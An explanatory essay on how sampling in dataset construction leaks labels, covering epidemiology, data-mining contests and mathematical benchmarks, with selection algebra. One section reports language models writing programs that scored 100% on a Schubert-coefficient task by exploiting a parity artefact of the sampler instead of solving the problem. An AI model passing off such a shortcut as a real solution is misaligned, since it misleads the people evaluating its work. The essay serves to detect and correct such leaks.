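# How dataset sampling can leak labels and let models learn shortcuts

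## What dataset sampling is and how it can reveal the label

Dataset sampling is the choice of which cases to include in the data used to train and test a machine-learning model. In a classification task, each example has a label, the answer the model has to predict, such as whether a scan shows cancer or whether two countries went to war. Almost no dataset includes every case, so someone has to choose which ones to keep. That choice can create a pattern in the data that lets a model predict the label without doing the task.

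Positives are cases with the property the model must predict, and negatives are cases without it. The natural population is the cases as they occur before any selection, with the classes in their true proportions. The sampler is the procedure, written down or not, that determines which cases enter the dataset and how the negatives are obtained. The selection rate for a kind of case is the probability that the sampler keeps a case of that kind. A cue is any feature of an input that predicts the label, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

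### Why designers leave cases out

Usually one class is rare. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, compiled a dataset of every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. The two countries were at war in only 1,042 of its 303,814 rows (0.34%). Many of the other rows are pairs like Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which have little to do with each other. Adding a variable means measuring it some 300,000 times, nearly always for pairs that were never going to fight. King and Zeng recommend keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which saves about 99% of the nonfixed costs of data collection.

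This sampling loses surprisingly little information. King and Zeng use logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability π that the event occurs. Each row adds to the precision of the estimated weights through the factor π(1 − π), which is largest at π = 0.5 and close to zero when π is close to zero. Peaceful pairs mostly have a tiny π, while pairs that fought usually have a larger one if the model explains anything, so an extra war improves the estimates more than an extra peaceful pair does. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) derives a matching result for very large datasets, where the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of events rather than the number of rows.

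Rare classes also make scores hard to interpret. Chau, Jenne and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics*, published nine datasets from research mathematics. One task is to predict the "mHeight" of a permutation, a whole number that depends on certain patterns in it. For permutations of ten elements, always guessing the most common value is right 94.2% of the time. Logistic regression also scores 94.2%, so its score is no evidence that it learned anything. Another task concerns the structure constants of Schubert polynomials, which are the coefficients in the product of two such polynomials when it is written as a sum of Schubert polynomials. Zeros vastly outnumber non-zeros among these constants, as *Numbers Already Carry Their Own Embeddings* (2026) also describes. Chau and colleagues kept only a fraction of the zeros, and in their data always guessing the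 most common value is right about half the time (between 49.9% and 52.3%, depending on permutation size).

### Common samplers

The simplest sampler keeps all the positives and draws some of the negatives at random. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. It changes the ratio of the classes, so anyone who wants true probabilities has to correct for that, but the features keep roughly their natural proportions within each class. For example, if the negatives are pairs of countries at peace, a random draw of them will have about the same share of island states as the full set.

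Other samplers take each class from a different source. King and Zeng retell, as a warning, a textbook example in which a study takes every liver cancer patient in the local hospital as a positive and a random selection of Americans without liver cancer as negatives. Besides having the disease, the patients differ from the negatives in having sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, so anything that goes along with seeing doctors will predict cancer in the data. King and Zeng suggest drawing the negatives from people who had the same test and were healthy, although the results then hold only for the kind of people who get that test. Matched negatives are negatives that have the same distribution as the positives on features that should not matter.

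A designer can also make negatives by altering positives, for example by swapping a name in a true sentence or replacing one half of a real pair of matching records. The advantage is that the two classes stay alike in most respects, but the edit itself may be visible. Editing the positives carries the same risk. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) describes such a case from a 2008 contest run by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Contestants had to find the hospital records of patients with pneumonia caught in hospital, so the organisers had to delete the pneumonia codes from the records. Where a patient had no other condition, the deletion left a record that was flagged as medical but listed no condition. In the test data, every such record was a positive.

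Rosset and colleagues won the contest with an AUC of 0.88. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance.) They estimated that a model using only the trace of the deletion would reach 0.84, higher than the second-place team's 0.83. A model could also pick up the trace by accident. One logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80 when it took the number of condition codes as a quantity. When they treated each count as a separate category, so that "no codes" could have its own weight, the AUC rose to 0.88.

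Programs that create synthetic datasets often pick the label first and then generate an instance to fit it. For example, a logic puzzle generator might make a solvable puzzle by choosing a solution and writing clues that agree with it, and an unsolvable one by adding clues until two of them clash. If the second method tends to need more clues, a puzzle's length predicts its label, even though length doesn't predict solvability this way among logic puzzles in general.

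### A worked example

Suppose there are 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are positive, and 10% of all cases carry some marker, such as a watermark or a particular file format. The marker is unrelated to what makes a case positive, so it appears on 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives.

First the designer keeps the 1,000 positives and draws 1,000 negatives at random. About 100 cases in each class have the marker. A rule that uses only the marker does no better than random guessing.

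Now the designer takes the 1,000 negatives from a separate archive, where 90% of the cases carry the marker. The rule "marker means negative, no marker means positive" is right about 900 of the negatives and 900 of the positives, or 90% of the 2,000 cases. Applied to the original 100,000 cases, the same rule finds 900 of the 1,000 positives but also labels 89,100 of the 99,000 negatives positive. Only 1% of the cases it labels positive are positive, the same share as in a random pick. Its AUC is 0.9 in the dataset and 0.5 in the natural population.

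The labels are all correct in both versions, and the positives are the same. What differs is that in the second version the chance of entering the dataset depends on the marker for one class and not for the other. (The algebra of selection makes this condition exact.)

Something very similar happened in the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition on detecting breast cancer from mammograms. The winning team found that the patient numbers, which looked arbitrary, predicted the disease (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008, *Breast Cancer Identification*). Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer. Of the 414 with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000, 1% did. Above 4,000,000, 1.7% had cancer, but all 18 of them had numbers up to 4,870,000, a range that included only three healthy patients. The team suspected that the data came from a mixture of medical institutions. The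 organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more positive cases.

### Leakage and shortcuts

*Leakage in Data Mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "which should not be legitimately available to mine from". Label leakage is therefore information about the label that reaches a model by a route that would be absent or illegitimate when the model is used. The longer journal version (2012) also covers data that are not independent draws from one distribution, and recommends strictly separating what a model learns from and what it has to predict.

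The definition depends heavily on what "legitimately" means. Rosset and colleagues, writing before that definition, give the example of a model that predicts sickness from the number of sick days taken. The association is real, but the sick days come after the sickness. They are less sure whether the patient numbers in the KDD Cup are a leak. Using a number would be fair, though odd, if it stood for a region where cancer really is more common and doctors meant to use the model across those regions. It is a leak if patients ended up in a group because they had cancer.

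Their main safeguard is to use only feature values recorded before the moment of prediction. That deals with the sick days, but it would not by itself deal with the marker in the worked example. The marker could have been on every case from the start, and the leak there comes from the choice of rows.

Not everybody would call that leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy counts sampling bias in the test set as a form of leakage. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, object that this is a different problem, because a biased test set makes the evaluation wrong without passing any knowledge from the test data to training, though they add that bias in the data can lead to leakage. Their objection is fair for a test set that merely has, say, too many young patients. But a marker that separates the classes only because of the sampler gives the model the label, which counts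 as leakage under Kaufman and colleagues' definition.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. A leak in the data makes such a rule available, but not every model will learn it. In the paper's toy example, a small fully connected network was trained on pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to sort the pictures by position, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it is built to respond to a shape in the same way wherever the shape appears.

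### Sampler-made cues and easy negatives

Two faults can give a model a high score for the wrong reason. One is a cue created by sampling, which predicts the label in the dataset but predicts it far less well, or not at all, in the natural population. The marker and the blank medical record are both examples.

Easy negatives are negatives that a true but uninteresting cue separates from the positives. For example, if a dataset has every war and a random sample of peaceful pairs of countries, most of the negatives will be pairs like Burkina Faso and St. Lucia. A model can do well by learning that small, distant countries with no dealings do not fight each other. This is also true outside the dataset, but it doesn't help predict which hostile neighbours will go to war with each other, which is presumably the question of interest. The random sampling is not at fault, because it accurately reproduces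 a population in which most negatives are easy.

Removing easy negatives can create cues that come from the sampling. Political scientists have tried restricting their data to "politically relevant" pairs of countries, such as those that share a border or include a major power. King and Zeng call this reasonable but point out that it changes the question and the population. The problem is worse if a designer filters only the peaceful pairs and keeps all the wars. Any distant pair without a major power must then be at war, so distance predicts war in the dataset even though it predicts peace in the world.

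### Neighbouring problems

Several better-known faults also inflate scores, and the remedies for them do not touch the sampler.

Overlap between training and test sets can also inflate a model's score. Apicella and colleagues describe studies of brain recordings in which segments from the same person appear in both sets, so a model can do well on people whose recordings it was trained on. Removing duplicates and splitting by person fixes this, but the rule in the marker example still scores 90% when there are no duplicates.

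Another problem is contamination, where a large language model has seen the test questions and their answers in its pretraining text. Newly written questions remove that advantage, but if the same procedure produces them, they still contain any cue that the sampling creates.

Annotators' habits can also create cues, which are harder to separate from the sampler's. If the people who write a dataset's examples tend to put "never" into false statements, the word becomes a cue. Geirhos and colleagues mention a language model that seemed to reason but dropped to chance when researchers removed superficial correlations from the dataset. Annotators' cues come from the way people write, whereas a sampler can create cues even in data that nobody wrote, such as scans or polynomials. The distinction is less clear when annotators are asked to turn positives into negatives, because then they are part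 of the sampler.

### Why a held-out test set does not help

To check that a model hasn't merely memorised its training data, designers usually test it on examples set aside at random. Suppose the designer sets aside 400 of the 2,000 cases in the second version of the worked example. These come from the same sampler as the rest, so about 90% of the negatives and about 10% of the positives carry the marker, and the marker rule again scores about 90%. Repeating the split gives about the same score, and a larger test set only makes the estimate of this misleading score more precise.

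In the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues, at least three rules separate the two classes. A network can sort the pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on held-out pictures from the same source, so one has to change the data to find out which rule the network uses.

One basic tool is a cross-sampler test, which trains a model on data from one sampler and tests it on data from another, with the task unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The other basic tool is a blind baseline, a model that isn't given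 the input the task is supposed to require. Geirhos and colleagues cite image-captioning networks that produce plausible captions without using the image.

In the KDD Cup, the link between patient numbers and cancer also held on the official test set. Removing the numbers would not have been enough, because the images themselves contained traces of where or when they were taken. Perlich and colleagues showed this using only image regions without cancer, so that the disease could not affect the result. From the 117 image features, a logistic model predicted which range a patient's number fell in, with an AUC of 0.865 for numbers below 20,000 and 0.75 for numbers above 4,870,000. Perlich and colleagues concluded that every contestant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it, and that all the reported results were likely too high.

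## Cases in which a model worked out the sampling rule

The team that found the leak in the KDD Cup had to guess how the organisers had assembled the data. In a synthetic dataset, the sampler is a short program, so one can sometimes prove exactly which cue it creates. In the clearest example, language models scored 100% on data from an open problem in pure mathematics by using a rule that is barely better than chance outside the dataset.

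### Schubert polynomials and their coefficients

A permutation of five elements is an ordering of the numbers 1 to 5, such as 12453. Its length is the number of pairs that are out of order. The length of 12453 is 2, because 4 and 5 both come before 3.

Every permutation has a Schubert polynomial. For example, 213 has x₁, 132 has x₁ + x₂, 312 has x₁² and 231 has x₁x₂. For three permutations α, β and γ, the structure constant is the coefficient of γ's polynomial in the product of α's and β's. If α is 213 and β is 132, the product is x₁(x₁ + x₂) = x₁² + x₁x₂, so the constant is 1 if γ is 312 or 231, and 0 for any other γ. Nobody has found a general rule for what these constants count. In the dataset of Chau and colleagues, a model gets the three permutations and has to predict the constant.

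Nearly all the constants are zero. There are 24³ = 13,824 triples of four-element permutations. The dataset includes every nonzero constant that comes from multiplying two such permutations' polynomials, and there are only 1,053, including some where γ has more than four elements. So at least 92% of the triples have a constant of zero. With six elements, at least 98.5% do.

Most of these zeros also follow from the lengths of the permutations alone. The degree of a Schubert polynomial equals the length of its permutation, and multiplying polynomials adds their degrees, so the constant can be nonzero only if the length of γ is the sum of the lengths of α and β. Of the 13,824 triples, 1,115 (8%) meet this condition, and with five elements the share falls to 4%. If the designers had drawn their zeros at random, a model could have identified more than nine in ten of them by comparing lengths.

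Chau and colleagues instead made zero cases that looked like nonzero ones. Their original sampler took a triple with a nonzero constant and applied one transposition, a swap of two entries, to one of its three permutations. The resulting triple had a constant of zero but differed from the nonzero triple in only two entries.

### The perfect programs

Chau and colleagues tested three language models from 2024 on this data in two ways. They asked the models directly for the constant, with up to 100 solved examples in the prompt. They also asked each model for Python programs that would compute the answer, collected 100 programs, and reported the score of the best one.

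| Elements | Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Direct answer | 76.4% | 64.7% | 58.8% |
| 3 | Program | 94.1% | 82.4% | 100.0% |
| 4 | Direct answer | 59.5% | 53.5% | 57.0% |
| 4 | Program | 65.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 5 | Direct answer | 58.5% | 51.5% | 57.0% |
| 5 | Program | 99.8% | 64.2% | 64.7% |

About half the triples had a constant of zero, so the direct answers for four and five elements were not much better than guessing. (In their text, Chau and colleagues credit o1-mini and GPT-4o with the perfect programs, but their table has GPT-4o Mini in place of o1-mini.)

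The best program was chosen by running all 100 on the test set, so the scores for three elements are hard to interpret. Those scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the test probably had only 17 triples. If 100 programs guessed at random, there would be nearly an even chance that one or more would get at least 14 out of 17 (82.4%). Luck can't explain the perfect scores for four elements. The current four-element test set has 421 triples, and the best of 100 random guessers would typically score about 56% on it.

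Chau and colleagues were surprised by the perfect scores and looked at the programs. They concluded that the models had reverse-engineered the sampler. The programs depended on whether the sum of the lengths of the three permutations was even or odd.

### Why one swap gives the answer away

Swapping two neighbouring entries changes the length of a permutation by exactly one, because only the order of that pair changes. Swapping two entries d places apart takes 2d − 1 swaps of neighbours, which is an odd number. Any transposition therefore changes the length by an odd amount.

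In a triple with a nonzero constant, the length of γ equals the lengths of α and β combined, so the three lengths add up to twice the length of γ, which is even. One transposition in any of the three permutations makes the sum odd. In the original data, the sum was even for every nonzero triple and odd for every zero triple.

For instance, the square of the polynomial of 12354 is the sum of the polynomials of 123645 and 12453. The triple 12354, 12354, 12453 has lengths 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. Swapping the first two entries of 12453 gives 21453, which has length 3 and raises the total to 5. The polynomial of 21453 has degree 3, so it can't appear in a product of degree 2, and the new triple's constant is zero.

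In the first version of their paper, Chau and colleagues state the condition backwards, with nonzero constants where the sum is odd. Their own example above contradicts this. The printed condition is also wrong under a different convention that some mathematicians use for these constants. In that convention, used by Robichaux (2026) in *Vanishing of Schubert coefficients in probabilistic polynomial time*, the three lengths have to add up to n(n − 1)/2, which is even for both four elements (6) and five (10).

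One part of the rule, that an odd sum means a constant of zero, is a theorem and holds for all triples. The other part, that an even sum means a nonzero constant, is an artefact of the sampler. Exactly half of all triples have an even sum. With four elements, at most 1,053 of the 6,912 even-sum triples (15%) have a nonzero constant. The share is at most 6% with five elements and 3% with six. Applying the rule to all triples of six-element permutations would find every nonzero constant, but at least 97% of the triples it picked out would have a constant of zero.

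The rule may also explain the score of 99.8% for five elements. The constants in that dataset are 0, 1 or 2, and 0.2% of the triples have a constant of 2. A program that output 0 for odd sums and 1 for even sums would get only those triples wrong and score 99.8%. With four elements, no constant is larger than 1, so the same program would score 100%.

### Did the models recover the sampler?

The scores alone do not show that a model worked out how the zeros were made. Suppose it had learned the length condition from its training data and wrote a program that answers 1 when the length of γ is the sum of the other two and 0 otherwise. The program would treat a necessary condition as sufficient, but it would still get 100% on the four-element data, because one transposition always breaks the condition. Chau and colleagues read the programs and describe the rule in terms of odd and even sums,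 so they may well be right about what the models did. Either program would get a perfect score only because the sampler never produced a zero with matching lengths.

The prompt may have helped the models find the sampling rule. Chau and colleagues told them that a combinatorial algorithm had generated the data, and asked them to analyse the underlying logic instead of relying on simple patterns. A model that takes this literally could reasonably look for the sampler. The models were also allowed to use Sage, the mathematical software that Chau and colleagues had used to compute the constants. A program could have solved the real task by multiplying the polynomials in Sage, but none of the programs used Sage.

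Neither the data nor the prompt mentioned length, so the language models had to rely on prior knowledge of the concept. Chau and colleagues count this as an advantage over small models that learn everything from the examples. Small transformers find it hard to tell from the list of entries whether a permutation's length is odd or even, since a single swap changes the answer. They do much better when the permutation is written as an inversion vector, which is more directly related to its length. A small network trained on the same data could therefore fail to use a leak that a language model can express in a few lines of Python. This is one reason to ask for programs when looking for leaks.

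### The repaired sampler

Chau and colleagues have since changed the sampler. It still starts from a triple with a nonzero constant, but it now draws a number from a geometric distribution, applies that many transpositions to γ, and then checks that the constant is zero. The current data has nearly equal numbers of zero and nonzero constants, with 1,052 zeros and 1,053 nonzero constants for four elements.

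This breaks the perfect rule, because two transpositions leave the sum of the lengths even. But odd sums are still more common among the zeros. Suppose the sampler stops after each transposition with probability p. The probability P that it makes an odd number of them satisfies P = p + (1 − p)²P, since it either stops after the first or makes two and is back where it started. This gives P = 1/(2 − p), which is more than a half whatever p is. The check for zero can only raise the share further, because it never rejects a triple with an odd sum. If the sampler draws again after a rejection, as the nearly equal counts suggest, the odd-or-even rule is still right about every nonzero constant and at least half of the zeros. That is at least 75% of a balanced dataset. With p = 1/2 it would be at least 83%. (The paper does not give the value of p.)

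Comparing the lengths exposes many more zeros, because two transpositions keep the sum even but usually change the length. With 12453 again as the example, and 12354 as both α and β, there are ten possible transpositions and so 100 ways to apply two in a row. Ten of these lead back to 12453, which the check rejects. Of the remaining 90, only 15 give a permutation of length 2, so comparing lengths exposes the other 75. Counting all possible numbers of transpositions, with p = 1/2, about 95% of the zeros made from this triple would have the wrong length.

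That is about as many as in a random draw of zeros, so most of the negatives are probably easy again. Some of the cue that the sampler created also remains. Of the six-element permutations, 14 have length 2, and only two of those appear in the product of 12354's polynomial with itself. For every 100 nonzero copies of this triple, the repaired sampler would produce about five zeros with matching lengths, so matching lengths would mean a nonzero constant about 95% of the time. This calculation covers only one short triple, so the figures for the whole dataset could differ. To settle the matter, one could take a program that compares only lengths and score it on the current data.

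Other scores on the Schubert data also suggest that something simple separates the classes. Logistic regression gets 88.8% for four elements, 90.6% for five and 89.7% for six, although it is unclear whether Chau and colleagues measured this before or after the repair. Logistic regression is linear, so it can't compute whether a sum of lengths is odd or even. One possible cue is that swaps tend to make γ too long. Of the ten possible swaps in 12453, eight increase the length, because they move a larger number forward past a smaller one. A weighted sum of the entries would partly detect this.

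*Numbers Already Carry Their Own Embeddings* reports much larger differences on the same dataset. A transformer with ordinary embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each input inside the model) scored about 50% at all three sizes. With embeddings built from the digits of each number in several prime bases, it scored 87.89%, 96.87% and 99.96%. The paper attributes the improvement to a representation that preserves arithmetic. But Chau and colleagues' ordinary transformer scored 94.6% for four elements, and even their logistic regression did slightly better than the new embeddings at that size. The 50% baseline therefore seems to reflect a failure of training more than the difficulty of the task. The paper also doesn't test whether the better model uses the lengths.

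### Replaced negatives in the Grassmannian data

Another dataset in the collection had a similar problem, which its designers found by looking inside the trained models. It concerns semistandard Young tableaux, grids of numbers in which the rows never decrease from left to right and the columns strictly increase from top to bottom. The grids in this dataset have three rows and four columns and use numbers from 1 to 12. The task is to tell which grids correspond to "cluster variables", building blocks of an algebraic structure on a geometric space called the Grassmannian.

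Cheung and colleagues, who first applied machine learning to this question in 2022, supplied the positives and the original negatives. Models trained on that data did very well. In a 2024 report on the collection, Chau and colleagues write that interpretability methods showed why. The models had simply learned that a positive can't have a 3 in the top right corner and a 10 in the bottom left.

This rule could be true of cluster variables, which would make easy negatives the problem, but it could not have separated the positives from a random draw of grids. The standard counting formula gives 13,026,013 grids of this kind. If the rule requires both corners to have these values at once, only 44,850 grids (0.3%) match it. For the rule to give a high score, matching grids must have been far more common among the original negatives than among grids in general. The cue would then come largely from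 the sampler, which agrees with the later paper, where Chau and colleagues blame "spurious correlations" on the sampling strategy.

Chau and colleagues replaced the negatives with random grids generated by Sage. On the new data, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, logistic regression scores 65.7%, a small feed-forward network 99.3%, and a transformer 99.5%. They take the high scores as a sign that there is something interesting to learn. They may be right, but the models had also done very well on the old data. The positives are a small minority of all grids, and random grids could differ from them in some simple way that nobody has looked for yet. The paper does not report examining the models' internals again after the change.

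For a third dataset, of matrices called weaving patterns, the designers made the negatives by altering positives, and added constraints to make the two classes harder to tell apart. They warn that a model may then just learn the sampling strategy. With seven elements their transformer scores 99.9%, and *Numbers Already Carry Their Own Embeddings* reports 100%. A perfect score is possible without any leak, since a fast algorithm can recognise true weaving patterns. But the test negatives come from the same procedure as the training negatives, so the score doesn't show whether a model learned the definition or learned to spot the alterations.

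### Removing the zeros that known theorems explain

More recent work on the Schubert problem treats easy zeros as a stage to get past. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model generates mathematical data, trains small models on it, examines what they learned, and turns the results into conjectures. It then uses mathematical software to search for counterexamples, which it can use as training data for the next round.

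At first the small models mostly rediscovered known theorems. Transformers trained on Schubert products pointed to the descent condition. A descent is a position where an entry is larger than the next one. Under the condition, the constant can be nonzero only if every descent of γ is also a descent of α or β. The system then searched for features among triples that passed the existing tests, which led to a second known condition. The same happened with Kronecker coefficients, another family of whole numbers that are often zero. Decision trees trained to predict the zeros relied on the largest parts of the inputs and so recovered a classical inequality.

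The descent condition also works on the swapped permutations above. Two swaps can turn 12453 into six other permutations of length 2, which the length condition does not identify as zeros. Since 12354 has its only descent at the fourth position, any γ with a descent elsewhere gives a zero, and all six have one. In this small example, two textbook conditions identify every zero that the repaired sampler can make, without any progress on the open problem.

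Filtering on a known necessary condition is safer than removing only the distant peaceful pairs of countries, because some distant pairs did go to war and would be the only distant pairs left. Every triple with a nonzero constant passes the descent condition, so removing the triples with a zero constant that fail it removes every triple that fails it. All the remaining triples pass, so the condition no longer helps predict the label. Whether another cue appears depends on how the designer samples from the remaining triples.

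Zeng and colleagues used hard-negative mining, which means looking for zeros that the available tests miss and adding them to the training data. This led to a construction, for every n from 5 upwards, of zeros that a whole family of geometric tests can't detect unless the tests keep all the relevant information. Without the mining, the system found six zeros that survived a known test, but it did not reach the general construction. Even with the mining, it reached the construction only after the researchers told it to look for one that would work for every n. Until then, it kept collecting examples that needed more and more information.

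Zeng and colleagues also found signs that a small model had not learned the underlying function. Swapping α and β changed one classifier's answers, although the order of multiplication can't affect the constant. In another test, they compared features extracted from a network against random projections of the same internal values. The extracted features gave an AUC of 0.9854 and the random projections 0.9855, so a high score was not evidence that the extracted features were meaningful.

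A separate experiment supports looking inside a model, which is how the problem with the grids was found. Zeng and colleagues gave two language-model agents the same predictions from a trained Schubert model and asked each for a general rule for choosing a swap that would make the constant positive. One agent also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers replaced part of the model's internal computation on one example with that from another. Its rule was right on both examples in 214 of 249 new pairs, compared with 174 for the agent that saw only the predictions. With one agent in each condition, the result is suggestive at best.

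### How far the cases go

The Schubert case shows that a sampler can create a perfect cue by accident, even when all the labels are correct and the designers are experts trying to make the task harder. It doesn't show how often this happens. Chau and colleagues found sampling faults in two of their nine datasets, but they don't describe a common check on all nine, and they investigated the Schubert data because a perfect score on an open problem was hard to believe. A cue that raised a model's score from 80% to 90% would have attracted less attention. Designers who never look inside their models have no such cues to report, so published cases would be a poor guide to how common they are, even if there were many more of them.

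## The mathematics of selection: when sampling adds information about the label

The odd-or-even rule in the Schubert data came partly from a theorem and partly from the sampler. For any feature of any dataset, Bayes' rule lets us separate what the feature predicts in the natural population from what the sampler added. It also shows why keeping every case of a rare class doesn't create a cue by itself.

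### The selection formula

If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 has about 2.2, and a probability of 0.01 has about −4.6.

Take any feature t of the input, such as a watermark or a word. Of the natural cases with this feature, a share P(positive | t) are positive. The sampler keeps those positives at the rate P(kept | t, positive), so their number in the dataset is proportional to P(positive | t) × P(kept | t, positive). The same goes for the negatives. Dividing the positives by the negatives gives the odds of a positive among the dataset's cases with feature t, and taking logarithms gives a sum:

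log-odds in the dataset = log-odds in the natural population + log [P(kept | t, positive) / P(kept | t, negative)]

The last part is the selection term. A model trained on the dataset fits the whole sum, and reconstructing the sampler means learning the selection term. The identity is standard in statistics. For example, *Conditional Density Estimation via Weighted Logistic Regressions* (2020) uses it to correct for a sampling scheme.

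The sampler changes how well t predicts the label exactly when the selection term, and so the ratio of the two selection rates, differs between values of t. Both rates can depend on t while their ratio stays the same. For example, a designer who throws away half of all blurred photographs, whatever they show, makes blurred photographs rarer but doesn't make blur a better predictor.

We can check this with the earlier marker example if we treat the archive as part of the same population. In that example, 1% of cases were positive with or without the marker, so the natural log-odds were −4.6 either way. The dataset included all the positives, but only 900 of the 9,900 negatives with the marker (1 in 11) and 100 of the 89,100 without it (1 in 891). The selection term is therefore ln 11, about 2.4, with the marker and ln 891, about 6.8, without it. Adding −4.6 gives log-odds of −2.2 and 2.2,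 or probabilities of a positive label of 10% and 90%, which agrees with the 90% accuracy found earlier by counting.

A feature t can become a cue even if the sampler doesn't use it. The selection rate for cases with t is an average over their other properties, so t can become a cue by correlating with a property the sampler does use. Nobody compared lengths when making the original Schubert zeros, but no zero with an even sum of lengths entered the data, so the selection term for even sums was infinite. By contrast, in the full set of four-element triples, an even sum has log-odds of at most −1.7 for a nonzero constant.

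The formula describes a sampler that chooses among natural cases. If a program generates the negatives instead, one can replace their selection rate with the frequency of t among the program's negatives divided by its frequency among natural ones. If the program produces something that never occurs naturally, like the blank medical records in the INFORMS contest, this ratio is infinite.

### Selection by label alone

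If the sampler's choice depends only on a case's class, the selection term is the same for every input, and no feature becomes a better or worse predictor. For example, suppose 1% of 100,000 cases are positive, and the designer keeps all 1,000 positives and a random 1,000 of the 99,000 negatives. A positive is then 99 times as likely to be kept as a negative, so the selection term is ln 99, or about 4.6.

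The probabilities do change, though. If a model fitted to the balanced data gives a case a probability of 0.9, its odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by 99 gives population odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 0.083. A case needs a probability of 0.99 in the balanced data to have an even chance of being positive in the population. If we kept all 1,042 wars in King and Zeng's data and an equal number of peaceful pairs, the selection term would be about 5.7, and a predicted probability of 0.9 would mean a 3% chance of war.

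This correction doesn't change the order in which a model ranks cases. It doesn't change the AUC either, because the AUC compares a random positive with a random negative, however many there are of each. Measures that pool the classes, such as precision, do depend on the sampling. If a rule catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives, 90% of the cases it flags in the balanced data are positive. In the population, it flags 900 positives and 9,900 negatives, so 8.3% of the flagged cases are positive.

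Epidemiologists worked out decades ago how sampling by disease status affects logistic regression. In *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, Breslow and Day show that it changes only the intercept, the constant that the model adds to its weighted sum of features, and leaves the weights the same. They stress that this assumes a person's chance of entering the study depends on whether they have the disease and not on their exposures, such as smoking. Their simple derivation also assumes that people enter the study independently of each other, which isn't quite true when the designer fixes the number of patients in advance.

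Anderson showed in 1972 that fitting an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data while ignoring the sampling still gives the maximum-likelihood weights, provided the features take a limited set of values. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, removed the restriction on the features. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling*, gave a new proof that, in large samples, no well-behaved method estimates the weights more precisely than this one without further assumptions about the features. They also point out that case-control data can't determine the original intercept.

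An analyst therefore has to get the true share of positives from another source. King and Zeng note that this is often easy, since a list of all wars may be available even when the variables that might explain them are not. In Zelig, a statistics package that implements their method, the user can enter the share as a single number or a range. Without it, Zelig doesn't correct for the sampling. It corrects only for a separate problem King and Zeng describe, that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events even with samples in the thousands.

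These results about the weights assume that the logistic model is true. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) points out that if the model is only an approximation, a case-control sample generally leads to different weights from those that best fit the whole population. A straight line fitted to a curve depends on where most of the points are, and sampling by label changes where that is. The selection formula still holds exactly, because it concerns the true log-odds. But a model too simple to represent the true log-odds can rely more on some feature after balancing, even though balancing added no information.

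### Selection by label and feature

Now suppose that half of all positives and half of all negatives have some feature, so that it predicts nothing. The designer again keeps the 1,000 positives and draws 1,000 negatives, but each negative without the feature is nine times as likely to be drawn as each negative with it. The dataset then has 500 positives with the feature and 500 without, and about 100 negatives with it and 900 without. The rule "feature means positive, no feature means negative" correctly labels 500 positives and about 900 negatives, or 70% of the dataset, but its AUC in the natural population is 0.5.

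Several weak preferences can have the same effect as a strong one. If the sampler favours negatives without the feature by only two to one, the rule scores 58%. If it does this for each of ten unrelated features like this one, the best rule that combines them scores about 70%. A designer who checked the features one at a time might not worry about any of them.

One cannot tell from such a dataset alone that the sampler is at fault, because random sampling within each class of a different population could produce the same proportions. If half the positives but only a tenth of the negatives in that population have the feature, drawing 1,000 cases from each class would give 500 positives with the feature and 500 without, and 100 negatives with it and 900 without. The feature is then a true cue, so the rule works as well outside the dataset as inside it. Neither more data from the same source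 nor a better model would distinguish the two explanations. That requires knowing how the sampler works or looking at natural cases.

Even selection that depends strongly on both label and features does no harm if the designer knows the selection rates. *Local case-control sampling* uses this kind of selection to save computation. A rough first model estimates each case's probability of being positive, and the sampler favours cases whose label is unusual given their features. For example, it could keep positives with probability 1 − p and negatives with probability p, where p is the rough model's estimate. The selection term is then minus the rough model's log-odds. If the rough model were exactly right, this term would cancel the true log-odds, and every label in the sample would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The analyst can subtract the known selection term afterwards to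 recover the true log-odds.

A similar calculation applies to models that choose among a very large number of labels, such as all the products in a shop. To save time, training compares the right label with a few sampled wrong ones. *Disentangling Sampling and Labeling Bias for Learning in Large-Output Spaces* (Rawat, Menon and colleagues, 2021) shows that the penalty on each wrong label depends on how often the sampler draws it, unless one divides by that frequency. It also shows that leaving this bias in can help with rare labels. This sampler picks labels, not cases, so it is only an analogy, but here too one can remove the effect if one knows the sampling rates.

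### Easy negatives need no distortion

Even when the selection term is constant, a feature can give a high score if the natural log-odds differ enough. Suppose 95% of positives and 10% of negatives in the natural population have some feature. If the positives are wars, for example, the feature might be a shared border. The designer keeps all the positives and draws an equal number of negatives at random. A rule that uses only this feature is right about 95% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, for an accuracy of 92.5%.

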